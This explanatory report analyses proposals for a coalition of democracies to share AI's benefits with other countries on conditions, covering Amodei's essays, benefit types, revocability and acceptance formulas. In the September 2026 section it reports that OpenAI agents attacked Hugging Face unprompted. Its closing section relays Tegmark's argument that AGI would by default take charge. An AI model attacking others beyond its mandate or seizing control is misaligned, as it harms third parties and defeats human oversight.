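# Conditional offers by an AI-leading coalition to share AI's benefits with other countries

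## What are conditional offers to share AI benefits, and who proposes them?

A conditional benefit-sharing offer is a promise to share some benefit of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with a country if that country does, or refrains from doing, something. The benefit might be access to the best AI models, the chips to run them, medicines that AI helped to discover, or protection against AI-assisted attacks. In return, the country might have to agree not to build rival systems, belong to an alliance, or adopt certain domestic rules. In most proposals, the offer comes from a group of democracies centered on the United States, because they hold most of the means of building advanced AI. This report calls the group the leading coalition, its strongest member the leader, and any country that receives an offer a recipient, whether or not it accepts.

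The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who outlined an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and developed it further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. American diplomacy has moved partly in the same direction, for instance with Pax Silica, the non-binding coalition on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from some of what Amodei recommends, so claims sourced only to him or his company warrant some caution.

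### Why a lead in AI might become a lead in power

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models available at a given time. Developers train such a model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. Many companies therefore guard the weights and sell online access that they can cut off.

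Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. The size of that lead is less certain. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the United States at roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 percent and the European Union at about 5 percent, but gives no source for the figures.

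Compute is also the ingredient that governments can most easily withhold because, unlike ideas, chips are physical goods, and only a handful of firms can make the best ones. Governments usually withhold it through export controls, legal rules that require a government licence before a good, a technology or access to it goes to foreigners. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and Amodei considers these rules a major contributor to the American lead. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Companies can also refuse customers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on users in China and other restricted regions to firms anywhere whose majority owners are based there.

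Amodei thinks AI will probably be the dominant source of both military and economic power. He expects that, if current trends continue for another year or two, companies will have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that can each do expert work. He reasons that a state with 100 million such workers could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

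The comparison illustrates an outcome but omits most of the steps towards it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances all matter in war, and ten million virtual weapons designers would still need factories to build their designs. RAND's older *AI and Geopolitics* makes a looser claim that is easier to accept, that nations' power could rise or fall depending on how they harness and manage AI.

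The value of any offer depends on how much a lead in AI matters, which is disputed. If it matters little, excluded countries lose little, and no government has reason to concede much for access. If it matters as much as Amodei expects, exclusion would be ruinous, but depending on a leader that could later change its mind might be ruinous too.

### The parts of an offer

An offer of this kind can be analyzed by asking who makes it, who receives it, what benefit it offers, on what condition, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Proposals usually cover the benefits at length but include very little about compliance checks and breaches.

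An offer is worth more when several governments make it, because one government can withdraw its own promise after an election, while a promise by ten fails only if several of them defect. The kind of benefit matters too. The provider can cut off access to a model over the internet at any time, but the recipient keeps a shipment of chips or a copy of the weights. The coalition and the recipient each need to be able to check that the other is doing what it promised.

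The two sides differ most in what happens when the other cheats. If the recipient cheats, the coalition stops the benefit, but if the coalition cheats, the recipient is left with its breach payoff, which is what it still has after accepting the offer and the coalition breaking its promise. A country that closed its AI laboratory five years earlier cannot resume where it left off, because its researchers will have moved abroad and its chips will be obsolete. Its breach payoff can therefore be much worse than its outside option, which is what it would have had if it had refused the offer.

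Writers often conflate three very different conditions: that a country stay out of the AI race, that it join the coalition, and that it adopt the coalition's standards.

If the condition is to stay out of the race, the country's laboratories must not train a frontier model. The country may otherwise remain neutral, buy Chinese telecoms equipment and regulate AI as it likes. Checking compliance would mean watching for large data centres and large chip purchases. Most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI, so they would give up nothing significant by making this promise, and the coalition would get little in return. Only the few states that could plausibly compete would make a serious sacrifice.

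A country that joins the coalition might keep its AI laboratory running and even receive more chips, but its government would have to take sides by enforcing the coalition's export controls against third countries, perhaps including its largest trading partner. Outsiders can observe much of this because export laws are public. Joining would constrain the country's foreign policy and trade, and this burden may be heavy even if the country would never have built a frontier model.

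To adopt the coalition's standards, the country would change its domestic law, for example by requiring safety tests before a company releases a model or by limiting how the police may use AI surveillance. It could do this without joining anything or closing the laboratory. Compliance is hard to see from abroad, since a security service may not follow the surveillance law.

### The entente strategy of 2024

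Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace, because it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore thinks democracies should have the upper hand when what he calls powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" at the best way to achieve this is for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would then use AI for military superiority (the "stick") while offering the benefits of AI to a wider and wider group of countries (the "carrot"). As more of the world sided with the coalition, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by accepting the same bargain.

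He cautiously compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, a programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Under it, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully.

The passage sets two different conditions, although Amodei calls the arrangement "the same bargain". Countries in the widening group get benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, which is a form of joining. Adversaries must "give up competing with democracies", which is a promise to stay out of the race, and in return they receive the benefits and avoid a fight with a superior foe. Since part of what adversaries gain is the absence of a threat, it is debatable whether "offer" is the right word. The comparison with Atoms for Peace fits the condition for adversaries much better than the condition for everyone else, since Eisenhower asked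 for peaceful use of the atom, not for help in spreading democracy.

Readers have filled in the terms differently. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an enthusiastic account, Corr (2025) has the coalition offer China AI-enhanced civilian goods and services only if Beijing ends its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. This adds a fourth condition, on military conduct, that Amodei did not state. In his essay, Amodei hopes that democracies can use superior AI to provide information channels that autocracies lack the technical means to block, and that this would gradually tilt the world towards democracy. Corr treats this as the next step after the deal, with the technology defeating China's censorship once China has accepted the benefits. A government in Beijing that read either text would have to weigh the benefits against its own eventual loss of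 power, which makes it much less likely to accept than the medicines and economic growth alone would suggest.

Amodei's proposal is also in tension with an earlier part of his essay. In a passage on poor countries, he writes of the dignity and equality "that we owe to every human being on earth". A few paragraphs later, he proposes that the coalition distribute AI's benefits in exchange for political support. He does not say which benefits, if any, a country would receive whether or not it supports the coalition.

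The word "entente" seems to come from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works largely on defence. In a footnote, Amodei credits the name to the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the same strategy. It is unclear which paper he meant, as no RAND publication with that title is easy to find. Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made a similar proposal, urging the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Jason Matheny, one of its four authors, was then president of RAND, but nothing ties the paper to the footnote.

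### The coalition of June 2026

By June 2026 the sketch had become a programme. Amodei now wants democracies to form a global coalition that makes membership steadily more attractive and life outside it steadily less so. He lists six operating goals:

- Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. He wants American export controls expanded and allied governments to adopt similar ones.
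- Members coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards and police and intelligence services can track misuse together.
- Members share AI's benefits through trade and regulatory policy. His main example is a common approach to medical approvals, which would speed up the testing of drugs that AI helped to develop.
- Members defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI, which covers cyberdefence, drones, classified compute and shared intelligence.
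- Members reject AI-powered repression and put safeguards for civil liberties in place.
- Members cooperate on employment and economic support, because a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

The item on sharing benefits is modest. It mostly covers smoother regulation, with one sentence on how coordinated deployment could help developing countries. The more valuable benefits, chips and protection, are listed under the supply chain and mutual defence. A poor country without data centres or a chip industry would get less from free trade in chips than South Korea or the Netherlands would, so the package as written appeals most to states that are already close to the coalition.

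Aligned democracies would join the coalition first, followed by "less naturally aligned" countries willing to meet the standards in exchange for the benefits. Ideally the whole world would join. If it didn't, the coalition would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" regimes still committed to repression. Amodei says the disadvantages of staying outside should be clear, and one of them would be being denied chips.

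Amodei's conditions have shifted towards standards since 2024. In the earlier text, he asked for support and, from adversaries, an end to competition. In the later one, members must reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards similar to those he recommends for the United States. These include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the American government's bulk purchases of data that people have shared with private companies. He describes these purchases as legal under current American law, so on a strict reading the United States would not yet meet the entry requirements of the coalition it leads. He also says that each nation would retain full authority over its own affairs. That can be true in the sense that any state may leave, but a state that wants the chips will have to write some of its domestic law to meet the coalition's requirements.

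The June essay has a fairly detailed plan for checking companies, with mandatory third-party tests and government power to block a dangerous model, but no comparable plan for checking countries. Amodei does not say who would decide whether a member had broken the rules or how a member could complain about the leader. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposed coalition as an alliance of like-minded democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. This fits the export controls but leaves out the invitation to countries that are not yet aligned.

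### Did the plan change in September 2026?

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower AI development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

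Coordination with authoritarian governments is a new element and a different kind of bargain. Both sides would accept limits because both fear an accident, and Amodei does not offer a share of AI's benefits in return when he outlines his three steps. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, notes that Amodei cites the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a precedent. Both powers in those talks kept large arsenals, whereas a China that had already given up competing would have little to limit.

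Amodei keeps the rest of his strategy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He still backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he summarises the third step as safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first. So the September essay adds a safety negotiation with the main adversary but does not change the offer to everyone else. It is doubtful that the two fit together, because Beijing would be negotiating limits with governments that openly intend to stay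 ahead of it.

### Two earlier statements

Similar ideas appeared before Amodei's first essay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included one in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay that predicts AI far beyond human ability within about a decade. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, devoted *Chips for Peace* (2024) to another. Its title echoes Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme.

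| Proposal | Benefit | Condition | May China be a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Peaceful uses of superintelligence, and a promise not to use it offensively against the recipient | Stay out of the race; accept safety commitments and limits on dual-use applications | Yes, once it is clear that the United States will win |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | A share in the benefits of safe frontier AI, above all for states that would otherwise miss out | Regulate frontier AI at home and help to keep non-members from undercutting the rules | The core commitments separate members from non-members and do not name China |

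Aschenbrenner mainly asks recipients to stay out of the race, while O'Keefe's condition combines standards with membership. Aschenbrenner's plan for China is close to Amodei's in 2024, which was to win first and then offer terms to a rival that has no better choice. O'Keefe's proposal differs in that the states making the offer bind themselves to the same domestic regulation they ask of others, which gives a recipient something to inspect before deciding whether to trust them.

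### The main doubts

A country will accept only if the offer is better than what it could get without a deal, and for China, the most important recipient, it may not be. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, while Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, objects that nobody wins a race towards systems that nobody can control. A country that does accept faces a commitment problem, because once the coalition has its lead and its rivals have closed their laboratories, it is unclear why the coalition would keep sharing the benefits, and both sides can foresee this. Treaties, inspections or chips already delivered might or might not hold the coalition to its promise. People also disagree about whether a proposal that links medicines to political alignment is an offer or a threat, since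 that depends on what poor countries may expect without any deal. The recipients have also had little part in writing the terms. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that the June essay mentions the developing world once, as a recipient of benefits that a coalition might choose to distribute. He doubts that a closed group can achieve either the verification or the legitimacy that global risks require.

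## What could be shared, and how easily could it be withdrawn?

The kind of benefit a recipient accepts determines what it keeps if the coalition breaks its promise. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and money.

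They also distinguish three motives for sharing. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Governments that lead in AI may have geopolitical aims, such as winning support for their export controls or persuading others to accept safety standards. Conditional offers mostly come from geopolitical aims, whereas recipients are more likely to care about growth or self-determination. The two sides may therefore agree on a benefit but disagree about its purpose.

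### Resources for developing AI

These resources are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Several governments can pool compute by jointly paying for a large computing facility, agreeing on who may use it and dividing up the time. Dennis and colleagues compare this to how states pool money for particle physics at CERN. A government, charity or company could also subsidize a developer's purchase of chips or rental of them from a cloud provider. Renting spares the developer a large purchase and lets the funder raise, lower or end the subsidy at any time.

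A country that wants the chips on its own soil also needs a suitable building, cooling, networking equipment, a steady supply of electricity and engineers to run them. Dennis and colleagues warn that one resource is worth little without the others. Engineers may be the hardest to keep, since reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

Sharing resources mainly serves self-determination, because a country with its own chips and engineers can build models for its own languages and diseases. In a blog post summarising the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis give the spread of powerful dual-use technology as the main security concern. How serious this is depends on how much is shared. The full report puts the compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about $78 million and suggests that a single training run might cost $1 billion by 2027. A modest national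 pool of compute would let a country adapt existing models but not train one near the frontier.

### Access to finished systems

With remote access, a user sends a request over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The model runs in the developer's data centre and the answer travels back. The developer can record the request, refuse it or close the account.

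Many countries can already buy access to AI models, so offering it is a benefit only if it is cheaper or the model is better than those on general sale. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, although users in rich countries might then disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could subsidise access or lend foreign buyers the money. The Export-Import Bank of the United States did so, but it authorised less than $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

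To use access, the recipient needs electricity, devices and a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world's people lack. Access mostly supports growth, and it also helps the leader's companies win customers before Chinese rivals do. Clare and colleagues consider sharing access relatively tractable and see misuse as the main difficulty.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led project that could either serve users in partner countries directly or transfer the trained model to a licensed company in each partner country. The second option falls between renting a model and owning one. The company could adapt the model and sell access at home, while an international agency oversaw the transfer. After a transfer, the leader could no longer cut off the country's users over the internet, and each licensed company would be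 another place from which spies could steal the weights. Developers can also publish weights for anyone to download, which gives recipients the most freedom but leaves the leader no way to take the weights back.

### Money

Companies could pay part of their profits to people abroad, directly or through an intermediary. Governments could tax AI profits and spend the proceeds on foreign aid, or set up an international fund that owns shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. The recipient needs little beyond a fair way of deciding who gets the money, and can spend it on things unrelated to AI.

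Money therefore suits the growth motive well. It does less for self-determination, because a country with money cannot buy chips that nobody will sell it. The main obstacle is persuading companies and governments to pay, since company directors have duties to shareholders and voters rarely reward generosity abroad. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

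### The Windfall Clause

One proposal tries to get round this reluctance by having companies promise early, while the promise still looks cheap. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. Their lead author later wrote *Chips for Peace*. They measure profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and offer these rates as an illustration:

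| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax, so a higher rate applies only to the profit above each threshold. Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in a year when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.3 trillion, which comes to about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company above the lowest threshold, and Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

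They concede that companies might use accounting tricks to escape the Windfall Clause, and that taxation might be better overall. But taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. In an earlier short version, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) count the ability to pay out across borders as a main advantage of the Clause and hope that it would make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model of a race to make a similar argument about companies. If every competitor has promised away part of the prize, winning is worth less, so companies are less tempted to cut corners on safety.

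The Clause requires nothing of the people who receive the money, so it is not a conditional offer. A government could turn it into one only by gaining control over the payments.

AI companies have made their own arrangements for sharing their wealth. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, before O'Keefe and colleagues published the Clause. According to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*, first-round investors could earn up to a hundred times their stake, and any further returns would go to the non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues knew of no other AI company with a comparable rule, and OpenAI was already planning to drop its own. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that since a restructuring in 2025, OpenAI's foundation has held 26 percent of the company, a stake then valued at about $130 billion.

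In October 2026 Anthropic said it would place 5 percent of its shares in a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) adds that the board may give the fund a further 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, which would make the 5 percent worth roughly $75 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing yet under the Windfall Clause, because its adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion and the clause's lowest threshold is more than $100 billion a year at the present size of the world economy. Pledging shares can therefore release money years earlier than pledging profits.

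A share pledge is also easier to redirect. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so it will control the fund's decisions and can choose how much to disclose. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that the companies have not decided who will benefit. Anthropic has mentioned payments to "specific populations", and Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes an OpenAI proposal for a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake. Neither company has promised other countries a share.

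The Windfall Trust, a separate project, still aims to pay everybody. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, it would hold donated wealth on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest. Its plans listed in OpenAI's *new policy ideas for the intelligence age* are for working groups and research, so it is still some way from paying anyone.

### Benefits that come from AI without handing it over

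A coalition could also keep the AI and share what the AI produces. Medicines are the most familiar example. A company uses AI to find a promising compound, runs trials and obtains approval, and the recipient country then gets either finished doses or a licence to make them. The recipient needs clinics and a working drug regulator, and a factory if it wants to make its own supply. Global health has a discouraging record of sharing, even without a contest over AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that countries which supply genetic material for research usually fail to receive the resulting products, such as those for pandemics.

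For cyberdefence, the coalition could use a capable model to find flaws in the software that runs a recipient's power grid or hospitals, then send back repairs. Sharing the repairs is safer than sharing the model, because a model that finds flaws can also help an attacker exploit them. The recipient would have to let a foreign power inspect its most sensitive systems, which some governments would refuse. Dennis and colleagues point out that helping others defend themselves also protects the helper, since cyberattacks spread across borders. They note that the United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

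A security guarantee is harder to value. The coalition promises to defend the recipient, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons it never hands over. The recipient may have to host forces or share intelligence, and it cannot be sure the coalition will keep its promise until somebody attacks.

### Why lasting benefits tend to be riskier to give

The table lists the benefits from those the leader could withdraw fastest to those it could hardly withdraw at all. Dennis and colleagues do not rank them, but their remarks on cloud services and on the difficulty of recalling AI once it has spread suggest this order.

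| Benefit | How quickly the leader can withdraw it | Help towards dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | Within an hour | Low, although the recipient could train a cheaper model on the answers |
| Rented compute abroad | Within hours | Moderate, since the recipient may train a model and download its weights first |
| Cyberdefence | Within hours, but past repairs remain | Low if the coalition shares only repairs |
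| Security guarantee | Within a day, or silently by failing to act | Very low |
| Yearly payments | At the next payment date | Low unless someone will sell the recipient chips |
| Medicines | Months for doses; a known formula stays | Very low |
| Shares or savings already transferred | Only by freezing or seizing them | Low, as with payments |
| Chips in a domestic data centre | Years, as the chips age | High |
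| Weights held by a domestic company | Perhaps never, since a hidden copy may survive | High |
| Trained engineers and knowledge of methods | Never | High, but slow to take effect |

For AI itself, the two scales conflict, because a country has a capability of its own only if it holds something that works without the leader's help, and the leader cannot easily switch that off. Remote access is safe to give because the developer keeps control of the model, which is also why the recipient cannot rely on it. Foreign users of Anthropic's Claude models lost access in June 2026.

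Researchers who worry about dangerous AI tend to prefer forms of sharing that are easy to withdraw. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to spread AI's benefits without spreading its dangers as an open question, and suggests API access with light monitoring for misuse. Such access would probably reassure the leader more than the recipient. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, want to transfer technology while keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, which becomes harder as a country receives more of the technology. Dennis and colleagues add that, in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a country that would have stayed out of the race decides that it has a chance.

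Revocability also helps the recipient. A leader that can stop a benefit if the recipient cheats risks less by sharing it, and may therefore offer a newer model or a larger allowance. Chip monitoring or joint ownership of a data centre might give both sides some control, but either would leave the recipient less independent than if it fully owned its chips.

Medicines and money largely avoid the trade-off. A country that has learned to make a vaccine keeps that knowledge if it falls out with the coalition, and cannot use it to build a frontier model. Savings also last, and are dangerous only if the recipient can buy dangerous things with them. These may be the most dependable benefits on offer for a poor country with no AI industry, but they do little for a government whose main aim is to stop depending on foreign AI.

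### One offer in three forms

Suppose the coalition offers a country benefits worth $1 billion a year, and relations break down after exactly five years. The country can take the benefits as remote access, a domestic data centre or a cash share of AI profits. In every case the coalition stops providing further benefits, but how much the country keeps of the first $5 billion depends on the form it chose.

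**Remote access.** The coalition closes the accounts that morning. The country keeps whatever it produced with the model, such as software, translated textbooks and research results, but has no other asset from the $5 billion. If its hospitals and tax offices rely on the model, they need a replacement the same day. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a country more vulnerable than it was before the deal. The country could switch to models with published weights if it has the compute to run them.

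**A domestic data centre.** Suppose $600 million of each year's billion buys chips at the start of the year, the rest goes on the building, power and staff, and chips lose a fifth of their purchase price each year. On the day of the break, the newest batch is worth 80 percent of its purchase price, the one before it 60 percent, and so on down to nothing for the oldest, for a total of $1.2 billion. Without new deliveries, this falls to $720 million a year later and to zero after four years, although some of the chips would still run. Unless the leader can disable the chips remotely, the country can use them to run published models or train its own, and the coalition faces a hostile government with a working AI data centre.

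**Cash.** The country keeps whatever it did not spend. If it saved half of each payment and earned no interest, it has $2.5 billion, plus the roads or clinics that the other half paid for. The leader has given away no AI, but it has lost control of the money already paid, except for any savings held in its own banks, which its government could freeze.

On these assumptions, cash leaves the country best off after a breakdown and remote access leaves it worst off. The order could reverse if relations last. A billion dollars' worth of access to a frontier model might do more for an economy each year than a billion dollars in cash, and the country cannot use cash to buy a model the coalition has decided not to sell.

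## When would a country accept such an offer instead of building its own AI?

Suppose the coalition offers a country benefits in return for staying out of the AI race. A government that considers only its own country's interests will compare accepting with its outside option, which is the better of trying to build frontier AI itself and staying out without a deal. The formulas below make this comparison explicit. Their numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, since nobody knows the real ones.

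### The acceptance formula

Say that winning the race is worth 100 to the country and losing it is worth 5, because a country without frontier AI can still trade and buy some AI products from others. Racing costs 8 in chips, salaries and electricity, win or lose. If p is the country's chance of winning, then:

Racing pays p × 100 + (1 − p) × 5 − 8.

Staying out without an offer pays 5, the same as losing but without the cost.

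An offer that the coalition honours leaves the country with 20 in all, including the 5 it would have had anyway. Let q be the probability that the coalition keeps its promise, and b the breach payoff. Then:

Accepting pays q × 20 + (1 − q) × b.

The country accepts if it expects to get more from the offer than from racing or staying out. Its payoff if the coalition breaks its promise, b, is 5 if it simply returns to where it started. A country that has come to depend on the coalition might end up with 0.

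| Chance of winning (p) | Racing pays | Without an offer, the country | Accepts if b = 5 | Accepts if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.05 | stays out | q is above 0 | q is above 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | races | q is above 0.1 | q is above 0.325 |
| 0.4 | 35 | races | never | never |

A country with a 1 percent chance of winning the race would be worse off racing, so it would stay out even without an offer. It would accept the benefits, but the coalition would get no extra restraint in exchange. If a breach by the coalition would leave the country with nothing, however, accepting would risk the payoff of 5 it is sure to get by refusing. Even this country should then refuse unless it thinks the coalition is more than 25 percent likely to keep its word.

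A country with a 10 percent chance of winning the race does only slightly better by racing than by staying out (6.5 against 5), so the offer can persuade it not to race. It does better by accepting if it thinks the coalition has more than a one in ten chance of keeping its promise. If dependence on the coalition would leave it with a payoff of 0 after a broken promise, that chance must be more than about one in three.

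The rival with a 40 percent chance expects 35 from racing, so it turns down an offer of 20 even if it is certain the coalition will deliver. If it thinks the coalition has an even chance of delivering, the offer would have to exceed 65, because the rival would end up with 5 if the coalition didn't deliver.

With these numbers, an offer of 20 from a perfectly reliable coalition changes a country's behaviour only if p is between about 0.08 and 0.24. At q = 0.5, the upper limit drops to about 0.16. The offer therefore works best on middle powers with a serious AI industry and worst on the strongest rival, whose restraint matters most.

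Even the middle band may hold few countries. If The Korea Times' estimate of compute shares is roughly right, hardly any country besides the United States and China has at least an 8 percent chance of winning outright. But a country may want its own AI even if it doesn't expect to come first. If a losing programme still leaves it with home-grown models and trained engineers, and this raises the value of losing after a race from 5 to 15, then racing is worth 7.85 even at p = 0.01. The country would then race without an offer, but would accept one if q exceeds 0.19.

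### What would the rival's restraint cost?

The coalition can also change the rival's decision without raising the offer. Amodei's plan pairs the offer with export controls, which reduce p. If a chip shortage cuts the rival's chance from 0.4 to 0.2, racing is worth 16 to the rival, and an offer of 20 succeeds once q exceeds about 0.73. So on paper the offer needs the controls to succeed, at least with a strong rival. In practice the controls may not halve the rival's chances, and they may also make the rival trust the coalition less, which lowers q.

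The deal must also benefit the leader. Suppose that either the leader or the rival must win, that both value the outcomes in the same way, and that each unit of benefit the leader shares reduces its own payoff by one unit. While the rival races, the leader expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 62 before its own costs. If the rival stops, the leader gets 100, a gain of 38. The rival needs 35, which is 30 more than it would have by staying out for nothing. If both sides trust the promise, they could therefore agree on any additional benefit between 30 and 38.

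At q = 0.5 there is no deal. The rival now asks for 65, which is 60 more than the 5, and a leader that meant to keep its word would be giving up 60 for something worth 38. Only a leader that expected to cheat would make such an offer, and the rival can work this out. The commitment problem, rather than a shortage of benefits to share, therefore prevents a deal in this example.

### Benefits or a share of power?

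Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, reaches a similar view of China without a formula. He argues for what he calls strategic benefit-sharing, in which the United States shares some of the gains from AI as its side of a trade. He also supports sharing for the sake of global welfare, but thinks people have neglected its use in bargaining. His precedent is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and also gave the United States stronger allies and new markets.

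He sees two main uses for shared benefits. They could compensate countries for the burden of joining a coalition on safe AI, as O'Keefe proposes in *Chips for Peace*. They could also protect the American lead, giving the leading project time to slow down for safety research and testing. To protect its lead, the United States might give competitors narrow AI models that mostly help with defence, if they stop certain high-risk development and do not steal model weights. It might also give allies in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, money and protection in return for secure supplies and stronger export controls.

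Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade a country to make a large sacrifice, such as closing its advanced AI programme. For that, he thinks the United States may have to share power, meaning technology, military capability or a say over its most advanced models that significantly strengthens the other state. Otherwise, China could fear that the Americans would break the agreement, keep sole control of a powerful technology and give China little in return for its restraint. He adds that China might attack American data centres to prevent that outcome. The formula does not account for an attack, but a rival that could carry one out has a better outside option than racing alone gives it.

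Sharing power makes the deal more valuable if the leader honours it and leaves the recipient stronger if the leader does not. Suppose the coalition offers the rival with p = 0.4 a stake worth 45, which would fall to 25 if the coalition broke the deal, perhaps because the rival already holds a copy of the weights. Accepting is then worth 25 + 20q, so the rival agrees if q exceeds 0.5. If a breach would leave the rival with only 5, q would have to exceed 0.75.

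The coalition wants a lead, and sharing AI's benefits would give part of it away. Justen's list of possible benefits leaves out most of what might count as power. It includes models one to three generations behind the best, monitored access, seats on working groups, and protection in war, all chosen because offering them would probably not end the United States' lead. By his argument, these benefits would suit middle powers better than China, which has declared that it seeks to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Stafford and Trager, two researchers on international technology races, note.

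### Tegmark's objection

Everything so far assumes that winning is worth 100. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks there is no such prize for the most powerful systems. He wrote *The Hopium Wars* in 2024 to argue against Amodei's entente strategy, and in particular against a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans.

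Tegmark argues that humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, if the West scales up quickly, China will too, and both will neglect safety to win. He calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects AGI would by default end up in charge, whichever government had paid for it.

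He cites the lack of a convincing plan as part of his evidence. He says most work on making language models safe trains them not to produce harmful text, which does little to determine what goals a more capable system would pursue. He also argues that a company with a real solution would publish it, because if it lost the race, it would much rather have a competitor control AGI than have nobody control it. Regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001 percent per hour, and he wants comparable numerical guarantees before anyone builds AGI.

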